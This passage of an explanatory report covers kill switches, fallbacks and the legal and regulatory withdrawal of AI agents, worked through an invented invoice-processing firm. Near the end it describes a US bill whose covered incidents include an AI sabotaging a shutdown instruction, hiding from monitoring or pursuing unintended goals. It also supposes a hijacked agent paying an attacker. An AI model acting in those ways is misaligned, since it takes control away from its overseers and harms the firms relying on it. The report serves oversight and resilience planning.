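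Cloudflare checks web traffic against lists of rules, and the switch makes the software skip a rule that misbehaves. Engineers had used the switch successfully several times, but never on an "execute" rule, which starts a second list of rules. The rule behind the testing tool was of this type. The software skipped it correctly, then looked for the second list's results, which didn't exist. It crashed on each affected request and returned an error to the visitor. The fault had been in the code for years.

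The error began at 08:47 UTC and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later.

The change reached every server within seconds because the switch used a system without gradual rollout. Kill switches are meant to be fast, but this change wasn't urgent. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so Cloudflare could have turned it off on a few servers first. It had already planned gradual rollouts for such settings after a longer outage on 18 November but had not finished them. Two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) prioritized this kind of work above everything else. For an urgent switch, even a 10-second trial on one server could reveal a crash. The invoice agent would make 50 calls in that time.

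A reliability engineer still recommends kill switches despite Cloudflare's experience, because every system eventually behaves in ways nobody expected (Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, 2025).

tianpan.co suggests testing each switch once a quarter in a copy of the live system, since a later change may have renamed the setting or broken the code that takes over. American exchanges run four industry-wide tests of their trading halts a year. When they prepared the first test of reopening after a full-day closure, in 2019, they discovered that the main exchanges planned to open the next morning in different ways. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. The invented firm should likewise test how the agent comes back as well as how it stops, and it should test every flag, because success with the payments flag says little about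 the memory flag.

### Keep the switch independent of what it stops

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's services is allowed. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers had added a new check on 29 May and installed it region by region. The faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. On 12 June someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again.

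Google's new code had no feature flag, but it had a "red button" that turned off the faulty check. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) calls this puzzling, because engineers usually build such a button with a flag. Google found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25, and had applied it everywhere within 40. Google writes that a flag would have exposed the fault in testing, but only a test that included a policy with blank fields would have done so. Even without such a test, a flag would have helped by letting Google turn on the check one region at a time.

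The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

A more direct failure of independence occurred on 20 October 2026 at a Google data centre in the London region. According to Google Cloud (2026), one of its two power lines was disconnected for repairs when the other failed. The controller that should have started the generators measured voltage on the disconnected line at a point before the break, so it registered a healthy supply. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely through the same controller, which blocked them because of the same wrong reading. They began switching to a standby line instead, but the batteries ran out before they finished.

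If the invoice firm's only way to turn off the agent is a web page behind the company login, an attack on the login server could disable the switch. Staff should be able to reach the switch with the emergency login and from a computer that the agent can't access. The breaker's measurements should be independent as well. The MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the S&P 500 index, so that trading halts would not depend on a single calculation.

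### Restart gradually

Google's red button stopped the crashes, but in its largest regions many copies of Service Control then restarted at the same time and overloaded the database they all read from. The button took 40 minutes to apply, while full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some of the traffic to other databases.

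Service Control lacked a standard protection called randomised exponential backoff. With this method, a program that fails to connect waits about 1 second before trying again, then 2, then 4, then 8, plus a random amount each time. The growing waits give the database time to recover, and the random amounts keep thousands of programs from trying again at the same instant.

Google restored service more carefully after the London power failure. The server halls had power again at 08:20, but engineers didn't start letting traffic back into the affected zone until 11:45, after they had checked the storage systems. They also held back services that would have slowed the storage recovery.

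The invoice agent could cause a surge of its own. If the breaker stays open for two hours, 100 invoices arrive, staff handle about 25, and 75 are left. At 5 calls a second and one call per posting, the agent would clear them in 15 seconds, long before a clerk noticed that the entries were wrong. The firm should instead release five under review, then 10, then 20, then the last 40, and reconcile each batch before releasing the next. Staff should first take out any invoices due that day and pay them by hand.

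## What should a system fall back to when the AI is removed?

A flag or circuit breaker can turn off the invoice agent's payments in seconds, but suppliers still expect to be paid. Some machines, such as lathes, are safe to stop, but stopping a ventilator can kill a patient. The invoice agent falls in between, because a day without payments does little harm, but after a month the firm could lose its suppliers. The firm therefore needs a fallback, meaning the people, rules or older software that take over a task once the AI is gone.

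### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them from the European edition. The standard doesn't cover AI agents, so the right-hand columns are an analogy.

| Category | Machine | Agent | When it suits the invoice agent |
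|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | End the process and revoke all credentials at once | A thief has the payment key |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Finish the current entry, hand back open work, then revoke | The firm is replacing the agent |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid | The firm is changing a setting |

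A category 0 stop acts fastest, but the machine may keep moving for a while. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains that a motor without power coasts down unless something stops it mechanically. Work an agent has already started can likewise continue after the agent is stopped, and a fence at the bank blocks it as a brake stops a motor. An abrupt stop can also leave work half done, such as a payment that has been sent but not yet recorded in the accounts.

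Category 1 avoids most half-finished work but leaves the agent with its authority a little longer. A hijacked agent could use that time to pay the attacker. If the firm suspects a hijacking, it should choose category 0 and have staff deal with any half-finished work afterwards. Category 1 needs a time limit even for a planned replacement. With a limit of 60 seconds, the invoice agent could make at most 300 more calls.

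*Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The same restriction makes sense for agents, because anyone who has copied a paused agent's credentials can keep using them. The trade magazine Control Design, writing about the American standard NFPA 79, says that a machine needs a reset after a category 0 stop. Many servers automatically restart a program that has ended, so the firm has to exclude the agent from automatic restarts before relying on ending its process.

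### How a spacecraft waits for help

Some systems can't simply stop, because they need power, heat or contact with their operators to survive until someone repairs them. Spacecraft therefore have a safe mode, a reduced state designed in advance to keep the craft stable while people deal with a fault. In safe mode, a typical spacecraft turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its batteries charged and its equipment warm, and listens for commands from Earth. It switches off its scientific instruments and abandons its stored schedule. The onboard software can enter safe mode on its own, but usually only controllers on the ground can end it.

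NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer and regained contact after about 80 minutes, and the planned observations resumed on 7 July. For the days around the flyby, engineers had programmed the probe to try to clear a fault and rejoin its schedule instead. Radio signals took some four and a half hours each way, so a probe waiting for instructions would have missed the planned observations of Pluto.

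A safe mode for the invoice agent might keep recording new invoices, sort them by due date and send suppliers a standard acknowledgement. It would stop payments, accounting entries and calls to sub-agents, and only the head of accounts could turn safe mode off. If the agent itself is under suspicion, a simpler program has to do this work, much as New Horizons relied on its second computer.

### A move to the roadside that dragged a pedestrian

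Self-driving cars have a safe state too, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. It usually means the car has stopped somewhere out of the way. On 2 October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach this state.

A human-driven car hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the path of the Cruise vehicle. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what followed and filed the firm's analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with the account of a law firm that Cruise also hired.

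| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop on top of her |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to reach the roadside |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Unusual wheel movement triggers a command to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

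The car's software could order an emergency stop on the spot or, after a less serious collision, a stop in the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and chose the stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software didn't accept the position and drove on at up to 7.7 mph.

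Without the wheel trouble, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without investigating. This finding is more credible because it damages Cruise, which commissioned the analysis. Koopman warns that the published version is heavily redacted and probably presents Cruise as favorably as possible.

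Cruise had planned its fallbacks by ranking faults in five "degraded states", from a minor one that let a car finish its shift to one that made it brake in its lane. But this ranking was based on how well the car could still drive. After the collision, the car could still drive quite well, so it was able to keep moving and dragged someone. When a safe state is chosen in advance, the system also needs to check that it can reach that state safely.

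Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for remote staff before it moved. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. The invoice agent's category 1 stop carries a similar risk. If the agent is misreading invoices and the firm tells it to finish its open work before stopping, it will make the same mistakes in that work.

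### When a whole fleet asks for help at once

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests that a backlog formed. The cars had mostly managed alone early in the outage, but a Waymo director told a city hearing that the difficulties grew as the blackout lasted into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

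The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. The same car may have stopped several times, so the number of cars could be much lower. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that at least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

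Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". This fits the city's count of three, but even a few instances can include a serious delay.

Pausing to ask a person for help is a sensible fallback when one car can't handle a situation, but it fails when the same event affects hundreds of cars, because they all need the same few people. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 4. If a blackout raises this to 16, the queue grows by 6 a minute. After half an hour it holds 180 requests, and the next car has to wait 18 minutes in the middle of a junction. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

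The phone line for emergency services had the same problem. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat every car separately.

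Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The eventual remedy supports his view because it was a decision about the whole fleet. Waymo suspended its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. San Francisco's mayor says he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). A better plan would have set in advance the number of waiting requests at which the company would withdraw the fleet.

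Wang reports that Waymo can now tell all its cars about a regional power outage, so they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking remote staff. This reduces the staff's workload but removes a human check, so safety depends on how well the cars judge these junctions on their own.

### What staff can do without the agent

The invoice firm also relies on a few people to cover for a fast system. Its agent handles 400 invoices a day and its staff can handle 100, so without the agent the backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 900 after three days. If the agent then returns at its usual pace and staff keep processing 100 a day, the backlog shrinks by 100 a day and takes another nine working days to clear.

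The firm can still provide a defined minimum service. Suppose only 80 of each day's invoices are urgent, because they are nearly due or because the supplier would stop deliveries if they weren't paid. Staff can pay those 80 and have time for 20 others.

But someone has to find the urgent invoices, which the agent used to do. Say the firm has five clerks who each process 20 invoices in an eight-hour day. If it takes one minute to open an invoice and judge its urgency, sorting 400 takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. The clerk who does this can process only about 3 invoices that day, so the total falls from 100 to about 83, barely enough for the minimum service. If one clerk is ill, it falls to about 63, which is too few. A simple program that reads the due date from each invoice would save most of the sorting time, provided the firm has set it up beforehand.

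The minimum service also has a time limit, because invoices that can wait today will become urgent later. If the other invoices can each wait ten working days, about 300 will fall due every day from the eleventh day on. Staff would then face about 380 urgent invoices a day. By that point the firm needs a repaired agent, temporary staff or another kind of fallback.

Older software or fixed rules could serve as a fallback. A rule might approve any invoice from a known supplier that exactly matches a purchase order and a delivery record. If this covered half the invoices, 200 a day would remain for the staff, and the backlog would grow by 100 a day instead of 300. Fixed rules can't interpret an unusual invoice, but they fail in more predictable ways than a language model does. The fallback needs its own credentials so that revoking the agent's doesn't disable it too.

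### Should the firm have to prove it?

Many organisations assume they could "switch to manual" but never try it. A proposal in discussions of AI safety would require an organisation that already relies on an AI system to show that its staff can run the service without it for 72 hours, within agreed limits on errors. The organisation would record how long staff took to gain control, how many mistakes they made and what share of staff had ever taken part in such a drill. It would also decide who may declare an emergency, so that a clerk who sees something wrong doesn't have to find a manager first.

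The firm could also run a first test before it deploys the agent, but the test is informative only if it uses the five clerks the firm intends to keep. At 20 invoices per clerk, the invented firm needed 20 clerks before it had the agent. Those 20 would get through 72 hours without difficulty, which would not show whether five could. The firm also has to repeat the test, because people leave and those who stay get out of practice.

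A three-day drill without the agent would leave 900 invoices unprocessed unless the firm added 45 extra days of clerks' work, which would cost $13,500 at $300 a day. In a hospital or a chemical plant, the drill could endanger people, so at least part of it should be run in a simulator.

The firm can get much of the benefit from smaller drills. Four times a year, it could send 80 invoices a day to the clerks for three days while the agent handles the rest. This would keep the clerks in practice without creating a backlog, but it wouldn't show whether they can sort 400 invoices under pressure. To test that, the firm could turn the agent off for one full day a year and accept three days of catching up.

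The 72-hour figure is fairly arbitrary. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's software for ten days after the Drift thefts, and a firm that had prepared for only three would have been in trouble. It makes more sense to estimate how long a replacement might take and test whether the minimum service lasts that long. If the drill has supplied realistic figures for speed and errors, the firm can calculate the later days instead of running them.

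### Do people lose the skill?

The drill matters more if people get worse at a task when an AI system does it for them. The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

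| Period | AI in use? | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the software, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before its introduction, equivalent to finding an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

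The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors may have missed more. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software, doctors found fewer adenomas than before it arrived (third row of the table), whereas trials of such software usually find an increase. Either the doctors' skill declined so much within three months that the software couldn't make up for it, or something besides skill had changed. The study is a good reason to measure performance without AI regularly, but it is weak evidence for the size of the loss.

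Older research on pilots suggests which skills fade first. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. By analogy, the firm's clerks will probably lose the habit of noticing suspicious invoices long before they forget how to enter one.

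New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The programmers were assigned to the groups at random, so this is stronger evidence that AI caused the difference than the Polish study offers. But the quiz came right after a short task, and the experiment didn't test whether people lose skills they already have.

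The closest case to the invoice firm is a company that automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and later gave up the software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2018) reports that the loss of skill became apparent only when staff had to do the work themselves again. A single case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on its staff's own view of what they could do by hand.

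The firm could have each of its five clerks process four invoices by hand every day, chosen at random so that they include difficult ones. Those 20 invoices would take one clerk's full working day, or a fifth of the department's capacity. That is a lot of time for practice, so the firm might prefer to do this one week a month.

### What remains after the system has gone

Even with a working fallback, traces of the agent remain in the firm's records and habits. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls these traces "AI debris", sorts them into six kinds, and gives a question for detecting each. The questions are shortened here, with examples for the invoice agent.

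| What remains | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | The agent marked a fraudulent supplier as "trusted" |
| Procedures | Do work steps still assume its output? | Managers skip a check that the agent used to do |
| Capability | Could staff do the task without it today? | No clerk remembers how to handle foreign tax |
| Accountability | Can the firm name who must put things right? | Nobody is in charge of recovering duplicate payments |
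| Harm to particular people | Does anyone still suffer from its past decisions? | A small supplier is still waiting for a payment that the agent wrongly refused |
| Distrust | Do outsiders remain sceptical, even if it never affected them? | New suppliers demand payment in advance |

Some of these traces can undermine the fallback. If the agent's mistaken "trusted" label stays in the supplier records, the replacement rule that pays known suppliers will repeat the mistake. So will a clerk who relies on the label because it looks like a colleague's judgement.

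Frimpong's scheme is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether its categories or remedies work in practice. One of the paper's two examples of withdrawn systems is a tool for rating job applicants, which Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned after it learned to mark down women. Recruiters had seen the tool's ratings, so their later choices may have changed, but Frimpong acknowledges that this is an inference and that no public evidence documents such a change.

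The second case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, after the authority had stopped using the system, government reports showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is clear evidence that harm can outlast a system, but weaker evidence about AI in particular, because officials demanded the repayments, and wrongful demands based on a paper list would also have left families in debt.

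Frimpong proposes a withdrawal procedure that starts by saving the system's outputs and decision logs before anyone can lose or alter them. The organisation then looks for contaminated data, compares its work steps with those from before the AI, and gives affected people a way to challenge past decisions. For the invoice firm, the search for bad data would be the largest job. The agent makes 100,000 entries a year. If staff rechecked 100 a day, they would need 1,000 working days to check them all, or about four years at 250 working days a year. The firm would instead have to search for entries that share a known fault, such as two payments of the same amount to the same supplier, and check a random sample of the rest.

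The procedure also requires the organisation to name a person responsible for the remaining problems. Frimpong recognises that an organisation that documents its own failures produces evidence against itself, and therefore expects the procedure to work mainly where customers or regulators demand it and honest disclosure has some protection. Naming the responsible person is easier before the agent starts work, when nobody has a mistake to hide.

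## Who may order an AI system withdrawn, and what must keep running?

The head of accounts can end the invoice agent's work. So can the company that provides its language model, by cutting off the firm's access, and a government can order the company to do that. Any of them can stop the agent without making the exit safe. The firm may still have to honour what the agent does after its authority is revoked. The agent's payment key may still work after the provider turns off the model, and a government can order a shutdown without considering who will pay the suppliers.

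### When authority ends in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to act. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal.

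A principal can normally revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even if it promised not to. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The main exception is a power given as security, such as a lender's power to collect a borrower's income if a loan goes unpaid. Actual authority can also end without a revocation, for example when a company starts to wind itself up. The company's AI agent could then keep paying bills without authority because its key still works.

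Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent acts for the principal. Suppose the firm revokes the invoice agent's authority at 17:00 but leaves its mailbox token active. At 17:20 the agent emails a supplier to accept a disputed invoice for $4,000. The supplier has dealt with the agent for months and has heard nothing from the firm, so it ships the next order. The firm would probably have to pay the invoice. If a clerk had phoned the supplier at 17:10 to say the agent's authority had ended, the supplier could not reasonably have relied on the email.

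An English court applied this idea in 1879. In Drew v Nunn, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority. A trader who didn't know this could still hold the man to the agent's dealings, because the man had earlier presented the agent as authorised.

A principal can also be liable for staying silent. Under the Restatement, if the firm learns that a supplier wrongly believes the agent is authorised and might act on that belief, it must take reasonable steps to correct the mistake. According to an older legal treatise, Chest of Books' *Sec. 279. Termination Of Agent's Authority*, anyone who has dealt with the agent before needs direct notice, while a published announcement is enough for those who only knew of the agent. The firm can compile the list of people who need direct notice from the agent's logs, which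 is another reason to keep them.

These rules were written for human agents and companies, and current law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person. That probably leaves the firm more exposed, because a court can treat the agent as the firm's tool and its messages as the firm's own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's actions, but the invoice agent, which isn't a legal person, can't compensate the firm for the document checker's mistakes.

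### A contract that makes revocation count as notice

Phoning every supplier takes time, and an agent that makes 5 calls a second can do a lot of business in the meantime. Blycha and colleagues propose a "legal kill switch", in which the revocation itself notifies the other parties. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

1. The firm enters the agent in an independent registry, which links it to the firm as the legal person responsible.
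2. The firm and a supplier sign a contract written both as text and as code. Each runs a program that checks every dealing against the contract before it takes effect.
3. When the firm revokes the agent's authority, a control system informs the agent's checking program and invalidates every credential derived from the agent's, including those of its sub-agents.
4. The revocation also goes to the supplier's program, which then refuses anything the agent sends.
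5. A log records when the authority ended in law and when the agent actually stopped.

The checking programs are fences, and much of the rest resembles the technical methods for revoking a delegation chain. The contract adds the legal effect. It can make a recorded revocation count as notice to the supplier and set who bears any loss before the revocation arrives. If the supplier's program is offline, it can rely on the old credential only until the credential expires. A supplier that promised to check credentials but didn't would struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on the agent.

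A contract can also narrow the agent's authority when ending it completely would cause a large loss, for example by letting the agent pay existing suppliers but no new ones. It can give a party time to correct a breach before revocation takes effect. This delay is reasonable for a late report but dangerous after a theft, so the firm should insist on immediate revocation whenever it suspects theft.

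The proposal is largely untested. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations that compare it with ordinary controls, but they have not yet published quantitative results. They say that the proposal's ability to prevent certain failures is a design claim that still needs a formal specification and a threat model. The protocol an agent would use to prove its authority also lacks a detailed technical specification.

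The contract also binds only the parties that sign it. Legislation determines whether a registry entry counts as notice to everyone else. An unregistered copy of the agent could still find people willing to deal with it, although participating companies would refuse.

The simplest part of the idea doesn't need a registry. The firm and its supplier could agree in an ordinary supply contract that the agent's authority ends when the firm sends a message to a named address, and that the supplier must check a status page before accepting any change above a certain amount.

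### When the provider withdraws the model

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day.

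The directive did not demand a complete shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A limited order can therefore become a full withdrawal if the provider can't tell which users the order covers.

The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the directive gave no details, and that the method it had seen revealed only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders could not easily check either side's case because the government had not published the directive.

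Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in late June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The company agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release. The Fable line has remained on sale, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a later version that is also available through the large cloud providers.

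The suspension probably did less damage than its length suggests. The consultancy Gartner notes that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited the immediate effect on organisations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A company that had used Fable 5 for a year would have had much more to replace.

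Providers usually give more warning. Google Cloud lists Fable 5's retirement date as "not sooner than June 8, 2027". On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought the company that makes the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models.

| Withdrawal | Notice to users |
|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |
| End of Cursor's access to OpenAI's models | 76 days, to a proposed date of 12 November 2026 |
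| Ordinary retirement of Fable 5 on Google Cloud | At least until June 2027, about a year after its release |

Customers also withdraw from providers. Bove reports that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. So a disagreement about permitted uses can end a service that still works.

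### What a sudden withdrawal would do to the invoice firm

If the invoice agent had depended on Fable 5, the suspension would have stopped it for 12 weekdays, from 15 to 30 June. With staff handling 100 of the 400 daily invoices, the backlog would have reached 3,600 and taken another 36 working days to clear after the model returned. The firm could have maintained its minimum service for only the first ten days, until the postponed invoices began to fall due.

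If the firm had switched to Opus 4.8 within two working days, the backlog would have peaked at 600 and taken six days to clear. But the firm would have needed to test the agent's instructions with the older model beforehand. Otherwise, software that switches models automatically could let an untested agent make payments up to the full cap of $200,000 a day.

When a provider withdraws a model, an agent that runs on it keeps its authority. The firm should therefore treat the withdrawal like any other exit, by revoking any authority the agent no longer needs and checking its unfinished work.

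Seventy-six days' notice gives a customer time to test a replacement, but if the model were dangerous, an attacker could also keep using it for that long. The firm therefore can't rely on getting notice, even from a provider that normally gives plenty.

The websites where an agent works can also shut it out. Zhang and Xu argue that this power discourages users from investing in agents, because they foresee that after months of adapting an agent to a website that can block it at any time, they will have little bargaining power. Their economic model also shows that if users had an unconditional right to bring agents, the agents' makers would spend too little on safety, because other people would bear part of the harm. The numbers in their simulations are illustrative, so they don't show how large either effect is. The argument about bargaining power applies to model providers too, since a firm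 that can use only one model is in a poor position to negotiate a renewal.

### The exit plans that EU banks must have

If the invoice firm were an EU bank, it could be legally required to plan for losing a provider. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The bank must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients.

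The bank must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. Article 28 also requires contingency measures in case the provider fails or its service deteriorates. For critical functions, Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the provider keeps providing the service.

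On 12 June, a transition period would not have helped a European bank that used Fable 5, because the US directive barred Anthropic from serving foreign nationals. The bank needs an alternative that would remain available through the same event, and another American model might not. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A model that runs on the bank's own computers would be safer from such an order, though the bank would have to maintain it and might have to accept weaker performance.

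DORA comes closest to the service test and is stricter in one respect, because a bank has to avoid harm to its clients, while the invented firm can choose a minimum of 80 urgent invoices a day. But Article 28 focuses on moving services and data, so the bank should add the agent's credentials, delegation chain and scheduled payments to its exit plan.

### The US proposal for a kill switch

Governments can already act against an AI system without a special law. Export controls stopped two models within hours, but they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, not to manage malfunctions. California took a slower route in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over an alleged lack of safeguards in its model testing, according to Blycha and colleagues.

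A bill in the US Congress would create a power for this purpose. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, disclosed that week, was the immediate occasion. The sponsor's text, dated 13 July, contains these main rules:

| Subject | Rule |
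|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Computing power used in development would cost more than $100 million at market prices |
| Companies covered | They offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Standing duties | Be able to stop the model, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down; report a covered incident within 15 days |
| Emergency order | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order proportionate action after determining that a covered incident has occurred |
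| Duties after an order | Preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm compliance |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition excludes incidents during structured testing.

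The bill would not cover the invoice firm, because the firm doesn't offer the model to anyone else. An order would affect it only as a customer. The provider would have to tell the firm about the order and its likely effects "to the extent practicable", but the bill sets no minimum notice.

The bill requires the Secretary, when writing the rules on shutdown capability, to consider graded measures, including slower operation, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill does not oblige the Secretary to make backups or the other measures mandatory. Anadolu Agency makes these optional measures sound compulsory when it writes that companies would have to be able to reduce computing power and disable individual capabilities.

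TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises concerns about the continuity of businesses that depend on such models, and the text contains little to reassure them. A provider can't build a backup for every customer because it doesn't know how each one uses the model. But it could keep an earlier version ready, as Opus 4.8 was in June, and the Secretary could reasonably require this.

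A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request counts as refused if there is no decision by then. The order stays in force during this process, which could take a week. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill gives customers no appeal, even though the invoice firm would accumulate 1,500 unprocessed invoices in a week with five working days.

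PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists new cosponsors for the bill from both parties up to 5 October 2026 but no roll-call vote. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Testing the arguments against the bill's text

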